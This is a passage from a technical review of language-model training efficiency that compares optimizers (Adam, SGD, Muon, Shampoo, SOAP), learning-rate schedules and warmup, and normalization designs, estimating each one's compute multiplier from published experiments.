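Gundlach and colleagues measured a multiplier of 1.67 for AdamW over SGD in their ablations. They also trained both optimizers at a range of sizes and found almost the same scaling exponent, which would mean that Adam saves the same factor of compute at any scale. However, SGD was less stable, and they found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with SGD at batch sizes above 128 sequences.

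Their SGD settings followed the recommendations in *Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025), a study of when SGD works for language models. In the main experiment, Srećković and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on 1.3 billion tokens, with batches of 64, 256 or 1,024 sequences of 512 tokens each. With batches of 256, they tried five learning rates, each with three momentum values and with no momentum. At the other two batch sizes, they tried three learning rates around the expected optimum. Adam reached about the same loss at every batch size. SGD matched it at a batch size of 64 and fell further behind as the batch grew.

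Because the number of tokens was fixed, larger batches also meant fewer steps: about 40,000 at the smallest batch size and 2,500 at the largest. Srećković and colleagues separated the two effects by also varying the number of steps. With more steps, SGD improved at large batch sizes too and could eventually match Adam. Larger batches increase Adam's progress per step, up to a point, but hardly increase SGD's.

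SGD finished ahead of Adam in two tests on larger models, under conditions that favored SGD. One model had 410 million parameters and trained for 500,000 steps on batches of eight sequences. The other had one billion parameters and trained for 850,000 steps on batches of 16. With model size and token count equal, the two optimizers use nearly the same compute, so Adam's compute multiplier in these runs was slightly below 1.

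The 1.67 figure therefore describes one setting. Gundlach and colleagues' batches were even smaller than these, at 8,192 tokens (64 × 128), which should have helped SGD. But their runs were short. Training a 3.6-million-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter takes only about 8,800 steps, and SGD might have caught up given more steps.

Small batches are impractical for large models because developers have to split each batch among thousands of chips. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on batches of 16 million tokens, about 1,000 times the batch size in the one-billion-parameter SGD run. At that size SGD would probably need far more tokens than Adam, and the multiplier could be much larger than 1.67. Similar scaling exponents at one small batch size don't rule this out, since developers usually raise the batch size as they scale up. Much of Adam's value is that it lets developers use large batches,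 and therefore large clusters.

The small-batch results also weaken some explanations of why Adam works. Smaller batches have noisier gradients, yet Srećković and colleagues found that the gap between Adam and SGD shrinks when batches are small. This is evidence against the explanation that text produces unusually noisy gradients and Adam tolerates the noise better. Other explanations are that SGD learns rare tokens slowly, or that curvature differs between parts of the transformer. These may describe when Adam wins, but Srećković and colleagues conclude that none directly explains why SGD can win with small batches.

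### Muon, Shampoo and SOAP

Adam treats a weight matrix as a list of unrelated numbers. Muon, which came out of a public race to train a small GPT-2 quickly, treats it as a matrix. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, a report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describe its update in three steps:

M ← μM + G

O ← orthogonalize(M)

W ← W − η(0.2 · √max(A, B) · O + λW)

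G is the gradient of a weight matrix W with A rows and B columns, and M is the momentum. Singular value decomposition splits M into UΣVᵀ, a set of independent directions whose strengths are the diagonal entries of Σ. Often a few directions are much stronger than the rest. Orthogonalizing replaces M with roughly UVᵀ, which keeps the directions but makes their strengths about equal, so the weak directions also contribute to learning. The factor before O scales the update to about the typical size of an AdamW update, so developers can reuse AdamW's learning rate.

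Computing a singular value decomposition at every step would be expensive. Muon approximates the result with Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. It first divides M by its overall size to get X, then repeats this step five times:

X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

Each step leaves the directions unchanged and replaces every strength x with 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵. For example, dividing a matrix with strengths 3 and 0.3 by its overall size changes the strengths to 0.995 and 0.0995. Over five steps, the weaker one becomes 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.10 and finally 0.71, while the stronger one ends at 0.70, so the tenfold difference almost disappears. The coefficients raise small values quickly but keep them from settling at exactly 1. Liu and colleagues found that ten steps gave a more accurate result but no better model.

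Shampoo, an older method, keeps running sums L of GGᵀ and R of GᵀG. *What really matters in matrix-whitening optimizers?* gives its update as L^(−1/4) · G · R^(−1/4). If L and R are computed from the current gradient alone, the update equals UVᵀ, which is G orthogonalized, so Muon resembles Shampoo without the running sums. SOAP uses L and R to find a better set of coordinates and runs Adam in them. All three methods apply only to weight matrices. With Muon, AdamW still updates the token embeddings, the output layer and the normalization parameters.

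### Announced speedups and weak baselines

Lion and Sophia, two other well-known candidates, calculate a separate update for each parameter. Lion moves every parameter by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its averaged gradient, and needs half as much extra memory as Adam. Sophia estimates how sharply the loss curves for each parameter and takes smaller steps where it curves more. The Sophia paper reported a twofold speedup over AdamW, and the Lion paper reported better results than Adam across a wide range of tasks.

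Liu and colleagues reported about the same gain for Muon, which matched AdamW with 52% of the compute, a multiplier of 1.9. They trained five models of 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 to 26 tokens per parameter. They searched for AdamW's best settings and used the same ones for Muon, so Muon had no advantage from extra tuning.

The fitted curves imply that Muon's advantage shrinks with scale. Loss falls as 2.506 · C^(−0.052) for Muon and as 2.608 · C^(−0.054) for AdamW, where C appears to be in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each), since that unit gives sensible losses. On these curves, AdamW needs about 2.3 times as much compute as Muon to reach the same loss at the smallest budget tested, 2.0 times at the largest (about 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP) and 1.4 times at 10²⁵ FLOP. Rounding in the exponents alone could put that last figure anywhere from about 1.1 to 1.7.

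Many of the other announcements compare the new optimizer with a poorly tuned AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, traced a widely used AdamW baseline to the GPT-3 recipe, which sets a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for models of about 100 million parameters. Tuning that rate alone made training with AdamW up to twice as fast. In one of their AdamW sweeps, the best rate was 0.008, about 13 times the GPT-3 value.

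Suppose, with invented numbers, that AdamW needs 10 billion tokens to reach some loss at the default learning rate and 5 billion at the best one. A new optimizer that also needs 5 billion has no advantage over well-tuned AdamW, but appears to have a speedup of 2 when compared with the default. An optimizer that needs 4 billion has a real speedup of 1.25, but appears to have a speedup of 2.5 in the same comparison.

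Sophia is a less obvious case, because its developers had tuned AdamW's peak learning rate. According to Wen and colleagues, the developers' program did not fully shuffle the training text, and AdamW's best learning rate was much lower when the text was poorly shuffled. With proper shuffling, Sophia gave no significant speedup for models with fewer than 500 million parameters.

Giving two optimizers identical settings can also make a comparison unfair. Wen and colleagues found that Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so a shared value puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. In one test with a 520-million-parameter model, doubling SOAP's learning rate from its best value eliminated its lead over a weaker optimizer. They also found that loss curves can cross while the learning rate decays, so the optimizer that leads halfway through training may not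 lead at the end.

### Independent benchmarks

Three large benchmarks have tested these optimizers under common rules. Wen and colleagues ran the first. For the second, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi trained 2,900 models. The third is AlgoPerf, an open competition. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analyzes its results. In the table, a mixture-of-experts model runs only some of its parameters on each token.

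| | Wen and colleagues | Semenov and colleagues | AlgoPerf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | transformers with 130M, 300M, 520M and 1.2B parameters | transformers with 124M, 210M, 583M and 720M parameters, and a 520M mixture-of-experts model | eight tasks, including image recognition, speech and translation |
| Tuning | one hyperparameter at a time until the loss stops improving | extensive search at about 20 tokens per parameter, mostly reused for longer runs | five trials per task, from one search space for all tasks |
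| Measure | tokens needed to reach the same loss | final loss | wall-clock time to a target |
| Main result | best speedup of 1.4 at 130M, about 1.3 at 300M and 520M, about 1.1 at 1.2B | AdEMAMix and MARS best at 720M | Distributed Shampoo 28% faster than the baseline |

Wen and colleagues tuned hyperparameters in three phases. First, they searched over all of an optimizer's hyperparameters, which for AdamW meant eight, in six combinations of model size and data. They varied one hyperparameter at a time and accepted a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. Second, they took the hyperparameters whose best value changed with scale and tuned only those in six further combinations. Third, they fitted curves to the best settings and extrapolated them to the 1.2-billion-parameter models. To check the extrapolation, they ran the full search once at that size for AdamW, and the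 extrapolated settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

The speedups come from a curve of AdamW's loss against tokens, fitted separately for each model size. The matrix methods Muon, SOAP and Kron gave the largest speedups at every size up to 520 million parameters. Methods that adjust each parameter separately gave an average speedup of less than 1.2 times. Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes faster.

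At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon, SOAP and NAdamW were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. NAdamW is a small modification of AdamW that adds a slight look-ahead to the momentum step. After training on 193 billion tokens, the Muon and AdamW models had nearly the same average score on ten benchmarks, 66.98 and 67.15. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

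The speedups grew with the amount of data at a fixed model size, and part of that growth may come from how Wen and colleagues measured them. When a small model has already seen many tokens, more tokens help little, so AdamW needs many more to close even a small gap in loss. A developer with extra compute would use a larger model instead. The compute multiplier, which assumes well-proportioned runs, should therefore be lower than the token ratio in the longest runs.

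Semenov and colleagues ranked the optimizers differently. AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower momentum average to AdamW, most consistently performed best, and MARS, which reduces the noise in successive gradients, was also among the best for the largest models. SOAP and Muon with weight decay beat AdamW in short runs at 124 million parameters, but AdamW narrowed the gap as training went on. Lion improved greatly when the batch grew from 16,000 to 131,000 tokens, and Sophia diverged in long runs at both batch sizes.

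Wen and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning at batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Noise reduction helps more in small batches, where gradients are noisier. Batch size can't explain the difference in Semenov and colleagues' larger runs, which used a million tokens per batch. Wen and colleagues attribute that difference to their own higher learning rates and to Muon's separate learning rate for the embeddings. These explanations come from one side of the dispute, but the role of batch size is consistent with the results for SGD, where it also determined which optimizer did better.

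AlgoPerf measured actual training time on fixed hardware and limited tuning to five trials per task. The winning entry used Distributed Shampoo and took about 28% less time on average than the NAdamW baseline, a speedup of about 1.39 times against a fairly demanding baseline. The speedup varied widely between tasks. In the results from Kasimbeg and colleagues, Shampoo was more than twice as fast as the baseline on an image transformer but only 7% faster on translation, the task closest to language modeling. A schedule-free version of AdamW won the division that allowed no external tuning, with a gain of about 8%.

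Liu and colleagues found a multiplier near 2 for Muon at 1.5 billion parameters, while Wen and colleagues found about 1.1 at 1.2 billion, and the reason is still unclear. The learning rate may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues settled on about 0.0009 for their 545-million-parameter model, while Wen and colleagues generally found 0.004 to 0.008 best at 520 million, although Wen's models were narrower and deeper, which can change the best rate. Batch size, which reached two million tokens in Liu's experiments, may also explain it. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon keeps its data efficiency at large batch sizes better than AdamW does, so Muon's multiplier may rise with batch size, much as Adam's does against SGD.

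### Muon in large training runs

Moonshot's first large test of Muon was Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters trained on 5.7 trillion tokens. Liu and colleagues also trained an otherwise identical model with AdamW on the first 1.2 trillion tokens. At that point, the Muon model scored higher on a mathematics benchmark (19.8 against 16.1) and a programming benchmark (37.2 against 29.3), but the two were nearly equal on general knowledge (60.4 against 60.2). Neither model's learning rate had fully decayed, and Wen and colleagues warn about comparing optimizers midway through training.

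Muon has since spread to some of the largest open-weight models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K2, which trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in loss, along with Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, according to PyTorch. Adoption on this scale is good evidence that Muon works in large runs and that several developers expect to benefit from it. It doesn't show how much compute Muon saves, because nobody trains a second model of that size with AdamW for comparison.

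The best direct evidence against a vanishing advantage comes from NVIDIA, where Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*) trained multi-billion-parameter models on trillions of tokens and found that both SOAP and Muon consistently beat AdamW. They matched the typical update size across optimizers so that learning rates would transfer fairly, and they had to modify SOAP to stop its loss from spiking at large batch sizes. These results make Wen's prediction for 7 billion parameters look too pessimistic, although a consistent lead could mean a multiplier of 1.1 just as well as one of 2.

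Other 2026 results are mixed. In controlled experiments, *Delving into Muon and Beyond* (2026) found that Muon did not consistently outperform Adam. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) reports that Muon's loss falls faster with data than SGD's in a model of about 100 million parameters. But it used batches of a million tokens, and SGD does badly at that size. The highest learning rate tested was 0.008, while Srećković and colleagues used 0.25 to 1 for SGD, so the SGD baseline was probably far from its best.

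Muon's extra matrix multiplications also reduce the saving. NVIDIA measured training speed on its GB300 chips with AdamW and with Muon. For Kimi K2, each chip completed 1,051 trillion model operations per second with AdamW. With Muon, it completed 1,029 trillion, plus 51 trillion for the optimizer. Muon added about 5% to the operations per token and 2% to the time. For the smaller Qwen3 30B-A3B, it added 5% and 4%. If AdamW needs 1.10 times as many tokens as Muon, Muon's compute multiplier is about 1.05 and its wall-clock speedup is 1.06 to 1.08. If AdamW needs 1.9 times as many, the compute multiplier is still about 1.8.

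Inefficient software can make Muon's overhead much larger. *Dion* (2025) puts the theoretical overhead at 0.5% for a run the size of Llama 3 405B, but notes that existing distributed versions repeat some of the work on many chips. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested diffusion models like those used for images and video, with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon's advantage per step held at every size, and its best score for generation quality was 13% to 19% better than AdamW's. But its steps took longer, which offset some or all of its advantage when the comparison used elapsed time.

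In small models, Muon's overhead can make it slower than AdamW overall. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared the two optimizers from identical starting points on two language models and two image models. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 comparisons at equal data. By elapsed time, Muon won on images but AdamW won on language, because the optimizer step in the standard Muon code took more than half of the training time. Muon was also more sensitive to poor tuning. With one setting drawn at random from each optimizer's list of candidates, the expected shortfall from the best result was 13.7% for Muon and 7.5% for AdamW.

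## Learning-rate schedules and warmup

Every optimizer update in the previous section contains a learning rate η, which developers almost always change during a run. They usually raise it from zero over the first steps, which is called warmup, and then lower it. Choosing between common schedules changes the compute needed by only a few percent if they fit the length of the run. A schedule planned for the wrong number of steps, or one that leaves the rate too high at the end, can increase the compute needed by far more.

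### Why the rate falls, and the common formulas

A high learning rate moves the parameters away from their random starting values quickly. But each batch is only a small sample of the text, so its gradient is noisy, and a high rate also amplifies the noise. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, illustrate the trade-off with a bound from the theory of SGD. With a simple convex loss and a constant rate η, the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss after t steps is at most

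(1 − ημ)^t · d² + ησ²

Here μ measures the curvature of the loss, d is the starting distance from the best parameters, and σ² bounds the noise in the gradients. The first term shrinks with every step, and faster at a higher learning rate, but the second shrinks only if the rate falls, so a schedule that starts high and ends low can reduce both. Neural networks don't have convex losses, but the bound is a useful guide to the experiments below.

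Four schedules are common. Suppose a run has T steps, of which the first W are warmup, and let p = (t − W)/(T − W) be the fraction of the remaining steps completed by step t. During warmup, the rate is the peak times t/W. After that, it is the peak times one of these factors:

- Inverse square root: √(W/t)
- Linear: 1 − p
- Cosine: ½(1 + cos πp)
- Warmup–stable–decay (WSD): 1 until the last D steps, then (T − t)/D

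The original transformer used the inverse square root, which doesn't require choosing T in advance. Linear and cosine schedules can also stop at a floor, often a tenth of the peak. The table gives the rate as a percentage of the peak in an invented run with T = 10,000, W = 1,000 and D = 2,000:

| Step | Inverse square root | Linear | Cosine | WSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
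| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4,000 | 50 | 67 | 75 | 100 |
| 7,000 | 38 | 33 | 25 | 100 |
| 9,000 | 33 | 11 | 3 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Why training needs warmup

Adam's first update moves every parameter by the full learning rate, and later updates tend to be smaller, as in the two-parameter example above. Kosson and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training*, reason that warmup must work by shrinking the early updates, since the learning rate only scales their size. Large early updates can change the network's internal representations too quickly. Kosson and colleagues derived a correction that scales updates according to the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio. It acts as an automatic warmup and reduces the need for a scheduled one.

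*Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (Topollai and Choromanska, 2026) found that warmup can also lower the final loss of runs that would have been stable without it. Its explanation uses a quadratic loss, where each step at learning rate η multiplies the loss along a direction of curvature h by (1 − ηh)², so the loss grows if ηh exceeds 2. If ηh at the peak rate is 0.01 in a shallow direction and 1.99 in a steep one, both directions keep 98% of their loss at each step. At half the peak rate, the shallow direction keeps 99%, while the steep one keeps almost nothing. Warmup therefore delays progress in shallow directions but removes error that would otherwise persist in steep ones.

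The best warmup can be much longer than the 1% to 5% of all steps that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives as typical for pretraining. Topollai and Choromanska trained models of 60 million, 100 million and 350 million parameters for 128,000 steps, and their best runs spent 23% to 39% of the steps on warmup. These runs used high peak learning rates and kept the rate constant after warmup. Adding a decay phase largely preserved the ranking of warmup lengths. At low peak rates, little or no warmup was enough. Smaller models and larger batches needed less warmup to avoid divergence.

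### When schedules barely differ

Gundlach and colleagues compared inverse-square-root, linear and cosine decay in their ablations and found that compute differed by less than 5%. Their standard settings include a 10% warmup and a minimum learning rate of one-tenth of the peak. They also say that schedules improve stability more than efficiency.

They describe the result as consistent with Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), who in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* called the choice of schedule "mostly irrelevant". That claim applied only if the learning rates added up to a large enough total over the run and the schedule included warmup and a final decay to almost zero. Kaplan and colleagues tested a model with three million parameters, and the loss varied by about 0.05 between identical runs. On Gundlach and colleagues' curve for the modern transformer, a difference of 0.05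 at a loss of 5.3 corresponds to about 17% of compute, so the older experiment could not have detected a 5% difference without averaging many runs.

The condition about the total explains why such different curves can give similar results. After warmup in the invented run, the average rate is 48% of the peak for inverse square root, 50% for linear and cosine, and 89% for WSD. Researchers who tune WSD usually choose a lower peak. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues, 2024) found that the best peak for WSD was about half the best peak for cosine, which would lower WSD's average to about 44% of the cosine peak.

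*Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024) turns this idea into a formula that accurately predicts loss curves for schedules left out of the fit:

L = L₀ + A · S₁^(−α) − C · S₂

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates so far, and S₂ grows as the rate falls. Two schedules with similar sums and similar final decays should end at similar losses, whatever their shapes. A schedule that keeps its rate high at the end has a smaller S₂ term.

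### Decay to zero or to a tenth of the peak

GPT-3, Llama 2 and many other models used cosine decay to a tenth of the peak learning rate. Bergsma and colleagues tested this final rate by training hundreds of models with 111 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The table gives their results for 610 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, with each schedule at its own best peak rate. The last column converts the losses to compute using the 2022 scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. The conversion is rough because the two studies used different data.

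| Schedule | Validation loss | Compute needed to match linear decay to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Linear to zero | 2.571 | 1 |
| Cosine to zero | 2.574 | about 1.02× |
| Cosine to a tenth | 2.590 | about 1.15× |
| Linear to a tenth | 2.591 | about 1.16× |
| Inverse square root | 2.665 | about 1.9× |
| Constant | 2.711 | about 2.6× |

The choice between linear and cosine decay makes little difference, but the final learning rate matters. *Optimal Linear Decay Learning Rate Schedules and Further Refinements* (Defazio, Cutkosky and colleagues, 2023) also found linear decay better than cosine for language models of 117 million to 3.5 billion parameters, though it describes only one learning rate for that comparison.

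The poor result for inverse square root seems to conflict with Gundlach and colleagues' 5%, probably because of where in the run they measured. One variant needed 1.87 times the default model's compute to reach their target loss of 5.3. With equal budgets, the default model must have reached that loss by about 53% of the way through its run. At that point in the invented run, the three schedules have rates of 43% to 53% of the peak, and none has finished decaying. The ablation could therefore miss most of the benefit of a low final rate.

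Decaying the learning rate to zero helps more in longer runs, where gradient noise limits progress for more of the training. At 2 tokens per parameter, Bergsma and colleagues found it worse than decaying to a tenth of the peak rate. At 200 tokens per parameter, with the peak rate tuned for each schedule, decaying to zero gave a 111-million-parameter model a 1.6% lower loss than decaying to a tenth.

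Their headline result is much larger. A 610-million-parameter model trained on 80 tokens per parameter with the learning rate decayed to zero beat one trained on 200 tokens per parameter with the rate decayed to a tenth of its peak. That is a 60% saving in compute, or a multiplier of at least 2.5. But both runs used the same peak rate, which favors decay to zero. For the 111-million-parameter model at 200 tokens per parameter, the gain was 2.8% at that shared rate but 1.6% when the peak rate was tuned separately for each schedule. The 610-million-parameter runs were also far from compute-optimal, so 1.15 is a better estimate of the multiplier.

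In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), however, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues found that decaying the learning rate to a tenth of its peak was slightly better than decaying it to zero. Bergsma and colleagues suggest that others could have missed the benefit of decay to zero because they used short test runs and compared schedules at the same peak rate. Low numerical precision can also hide the benefit. In Bergsma and colleagues' first nanoGPT experiments, decay to a tenth did better at the default learning rate, and training diverged at higher rates. Decay to zero did better only after they switched from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic.

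### Schedules that do not fit the run

Hoffmann and colleagues also tested cosine schedules 1 to 5 times as long as the training run, and found that performance was clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run. If the cosine schedule in the invented run covered 12,500 steps, the learning rate at step 10,000, where training ends, would still be 11% of its peak. It would be 54% with a 20,000-step schedule and 92% with a 50,000-step schedule, so in the last case it would barely have decayed.

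A fixed warmup causes a similar problem in short runs. Kaplan and colleagues used 3,000 warmup steps, or about 1.57 billion tokens, for every model in their scaling-law study. At 20 tokens per parameter, a five-million-parameter model would train on only 100 million tokens, so its run would end with the learning rate at 6% of the peak.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) corrected an unsuitable warmup by setting the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters. The change lowered the exponent that relates the best model size to compute from about 0.70 to 0.60, closer to the value Hoffmann and colleagues had found. It also lowered the loss substantially at small compute budgets but hardly at all at large ones. An unsuitable warmup can therefore make a method appear to improve with scale only because its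 small runs were badly trained.

Adding a cosine decay matched to each run moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, but it lowered the loss, and the benefit grew with compute. So a badly chosen schedule can distort a comparison of losses even when it barely affects the estimate of the best model size.

### One run for several training lengths

A model trained on a cosine schedule can be compared fairly only at the end of its planned run, so measuring it at 10, 20 and 30 tokens per parameter requires three training runs from scratch. With a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, a researcher can train the model once at a constant learning rate, save checkpoints along the way and run a short decay from each.

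Hägele and colleagues found that WSD with a 20% decay matched a well-tuned cosine schedule for a 210-million-parameter model. In a run of 200,000 steps, a decay of only 10,000 steps came very close. WSD also matched cosine on benchmarks with a one-billion-parameter model and in one short run at eight billion. *IMU-1* (2026) reports the same loss, 3.125, for cosine and for WSD with a 20% decay. But the reported losses all appear to be multiples of 1/64, so rounding could hide a difference of about 0.01. The paper also reports a higher loss with a 10% decay than with no decay, which suggests considerable noise.

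Although WSD matches cosine decay to a tenth of the peak learning rate, linear decay to zero can do better. At 80 tokens per parameter, Bergsma and colleagues found that linear decay to zero reached a loss 0.84% lower than WSD, which in turn beat decay to a tenth. Theoretical results differ on how long the decay should be. Schaipp and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, conclude that with a fully tuned peak, the decay should fill the whole run, which makes the schedule linear decay. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) identifies conditions under which the best fraction of steps to spend on decay shrinks as the run gets longer.

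WSD's main saving comes from reusing the constant phase across experiments. Hägele and colleagues estimated it for the models behind the Hoffmann scaling law, assuming four training lengths for each. For a model with N parameters:

1. Four separate cosine runs of 10N, 15N, 20N and 25N tokens use 70N tokens.
2. With WSD, one constant-rate run covers the first 22.5N tokens.
3. Four decays, each lasting 10% of its training length, use 1N, 1.5N, 2N and 2.5N tokens.
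4. The total is 29.5N tokens, or 42% of the original.

This agrees with their estimate for the full set of models, which falls from 5.59 × 10²³ to 2.36 × 10²³ FLOP. Porian and colleagues saved about as large a share of compute by leaving out decay, which hardly affected the exponent they were estimating. Their constant-rate experiments used 1.54 × 10²⁰ FLOP each, compared with 2.99 × 10²⁰ with cosine decay.

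None of this lowers the compute of a single run of known length, so it doesn't count toward the compute multiplier. But it reduces the compute needed for research and lets a developer extend a run without restarting it. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) notes that mainstream large-scale projects have recently adopted WSD. Bergsma and colleagues found that the best constant rate falls as training gets longer, which limits reuse because no single rate is ideal for every length.

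### Averaging instead of decay

Averaging saved copies of a model can partly replace the final decay. If a researcher averages four copies saved at equal intervals, the updates made between the first and second copies are present in three of the four, so they count at 75%. The next two groups of updates count at 50% and 25%, as if the learning rate had fallen linearly. *WSM* (2025) derives this equivalence in general and weights the copies to imitate other decay shapes. In practice the equivalence is incomplete, because a real decay also changes the parameters at which later gradients are computed. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging improved constant-rate models considerably but did not fully match a real decay.

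Schedule-free training builds the average into the optimizer. Defazio (2026), in *ScheduleFree+*, describes three sets of parameters: z, which takes the optimizer's steps; x, the running average of z; and y, where the model computes its gradients:

y = (1 − β)z + βx

With β = 0.9, y is mostly the average. The final model is x, and the learning rate never has to fall. *Through the River* (2025) found that adding a decay phase to such a run helped very little, whereas adding one to an ordinary AdamW run reduced the loss sharply.

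The method still needs warmup, and Semenov and colleagues found it worked best with a longer warmup than other optimizers. Earlier versions also fell behind at large batch sizes, which Defazio fixed by restoring the momentum the original method had removed. The improved version had no advantage in final loss at 20 to 100 tokens per parameter. At 1,000 tokens per parameter, a 500-million-parameter model reached the same loss in 31% less training time than with the best conventional schedule, a speedup of about 1.45. That run used about 50 times as many tokens as a compute-optimal one, so the result is weak evidence about the compute multiplier.

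## Normalization and residual-stream design

A transformer's normalization layers, which rescale the vectors that enter or leave each block, also affect how much warmup it needs and whether it trains at all. Published multipliers for normalization run from 1.09 to 1.87, but they compare different pairs of designs. They also leave out much of the benefit, which is that runs finish instead of failing. Newer designs change the residual stream itself, with reported multipliers of 1.25 to 1.58.

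### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Layer normalization (LayerNorm) comes from Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*. It takes one token's vector x, subtracts the mean μ of its entries and divides by their standard deviation σ:

LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + b

The vectors g and b scale and shift each entry. They start at 1 and 0 and are learned during training. Batch normalization, an older method, computes the mean and standard deviation across a batch of examples, which works poorly when batches are small or texts differ in length.

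Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the subtraction. Their RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the n entries:

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + xₙ²) / n)

The invented vector (9, 1, 3, 3) has a mean of 4, a standard deviation of 3 and a root mean square of 5. With g = 1 and b = 0, the results are:

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
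|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 9 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| LayerNorm | 1.67 | −1.00 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| RMSNorm | 1.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Multiplying the input by 10 changes neither result. Adding 100 to every entry does not affect the LayerNorm result but changes the RMSNorm result to 1.05, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.99.

Zhang and Sennrich hypothesized that only the insensitivity to scale matters, and their translation experiments support this. After 300,000 steps, transformers with LayerNorm and RMSNorm scored 26.6 and 26.8 BLEU on one test set, and both scored 27.7 on another. RMSNorm took 231 seconds per 1,000 steps, 7% less than LayerNorm's 248. A transformer with no normalization took only 210 seconds but failed to train.

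Trained models can get part of this saving without retraining. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (Guo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) shows how to fold LayerNorm's mean subtraction into earlier layers. This converts many LayerNorms into RMSNorms without changing the model's predictions, and makes the model 2% to 12% faster to run.

### Post-norm and pre-norm

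The original transformer uses post-norm. A block F (attention or feed-forward) reads the residual stream x, adds its output, and then normalizes the sum:

x ← LayerNorm(x + F(x))

In pre-norm, the block normalizes its own copy of the stream and adds its output to the original, which stays unnormalized until one last normalization before the prediction:

x ← x + F(LayerNorm(x))

Between any pre-norm block and the final normalization, the stream passes only through additions, so part of the gradient travels back to every block unchanged. In a post-norm network, the gradient passes back through the normalization that follows each block.

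Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, worked out what this does to the size of the gradients at the start of training:

1. Each pre-norm block adds to the stream, so the stream's expected squared length grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, L.
2. Normalization divides a vector by its size, and it divides the gradient passing back through it by about the same amount.
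3. The last layer's gradient therefore shrinks as 1/√L, so a network four times as deep has a gradient half as large.
4. In a post-norm network, every block resets the stream to the same length, so the last layer's gradient stays large however deep the network is.

Their measurements agreed. As they increased the depth of a translation model from 6 to 14 layers in each half, the gradient in the last feed-forward block stayed near 1.6 with post-norm and fell with pre-norm. Within a post-norm network, gradients shrank from the output toward the input. In a pre-norm network they were nearly equal in every layer, which makes it easier to find one learning rate for the whole network.

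This difference affects how much warmup each design needs. On a German–English translation task, a post-norm model scored about 34 BLEU with warmup and 8.45 without it, while a pre-norm model reached about 34 without warmup. The post-norm model also needed warmup when Xiong and colleagues trained it with SGD, so Adam's large first updates can't be the only reason.

The gradient explanation may be incomplete. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) found that post-norm gradients vanish only in the decoder, the half of a translation model that generates the output, and not in the encoder, which processes the input. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes a rival explanation, the amplification effect. At the start of training, a post-norm network depends more on the output of each block than a pre-norm network does, so the same small change in parameters shifts its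 predictions further. If this is the main cause, making each block's initial contribution smaller might stabilize post-norm training without moving the normalization.

### What the multipliers compare

| Multiplier | Baseline | New design | Model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | no normalization | LayerNorm | recurrent network for matching images and captions | Sanderson and colleagues, from Ba and colleagues |
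| 1.84 | "None" | LayerNorm | transformer, about 50M parameters | Sanderson and colleagues |
| 1.42 | "None" | LayerNorm | transformer, about 110M | Sanderson and colleagues |
| 1.4 | post-norm LayerNorm | pre-norm LayerNorm | BERT, a text-encoding transformer | Xiong and colleagues |
| 1.87 | post-norm RMSNorm | pre-norm RMSNorm | transformer, 3.6M | Gundlach and colleagues |
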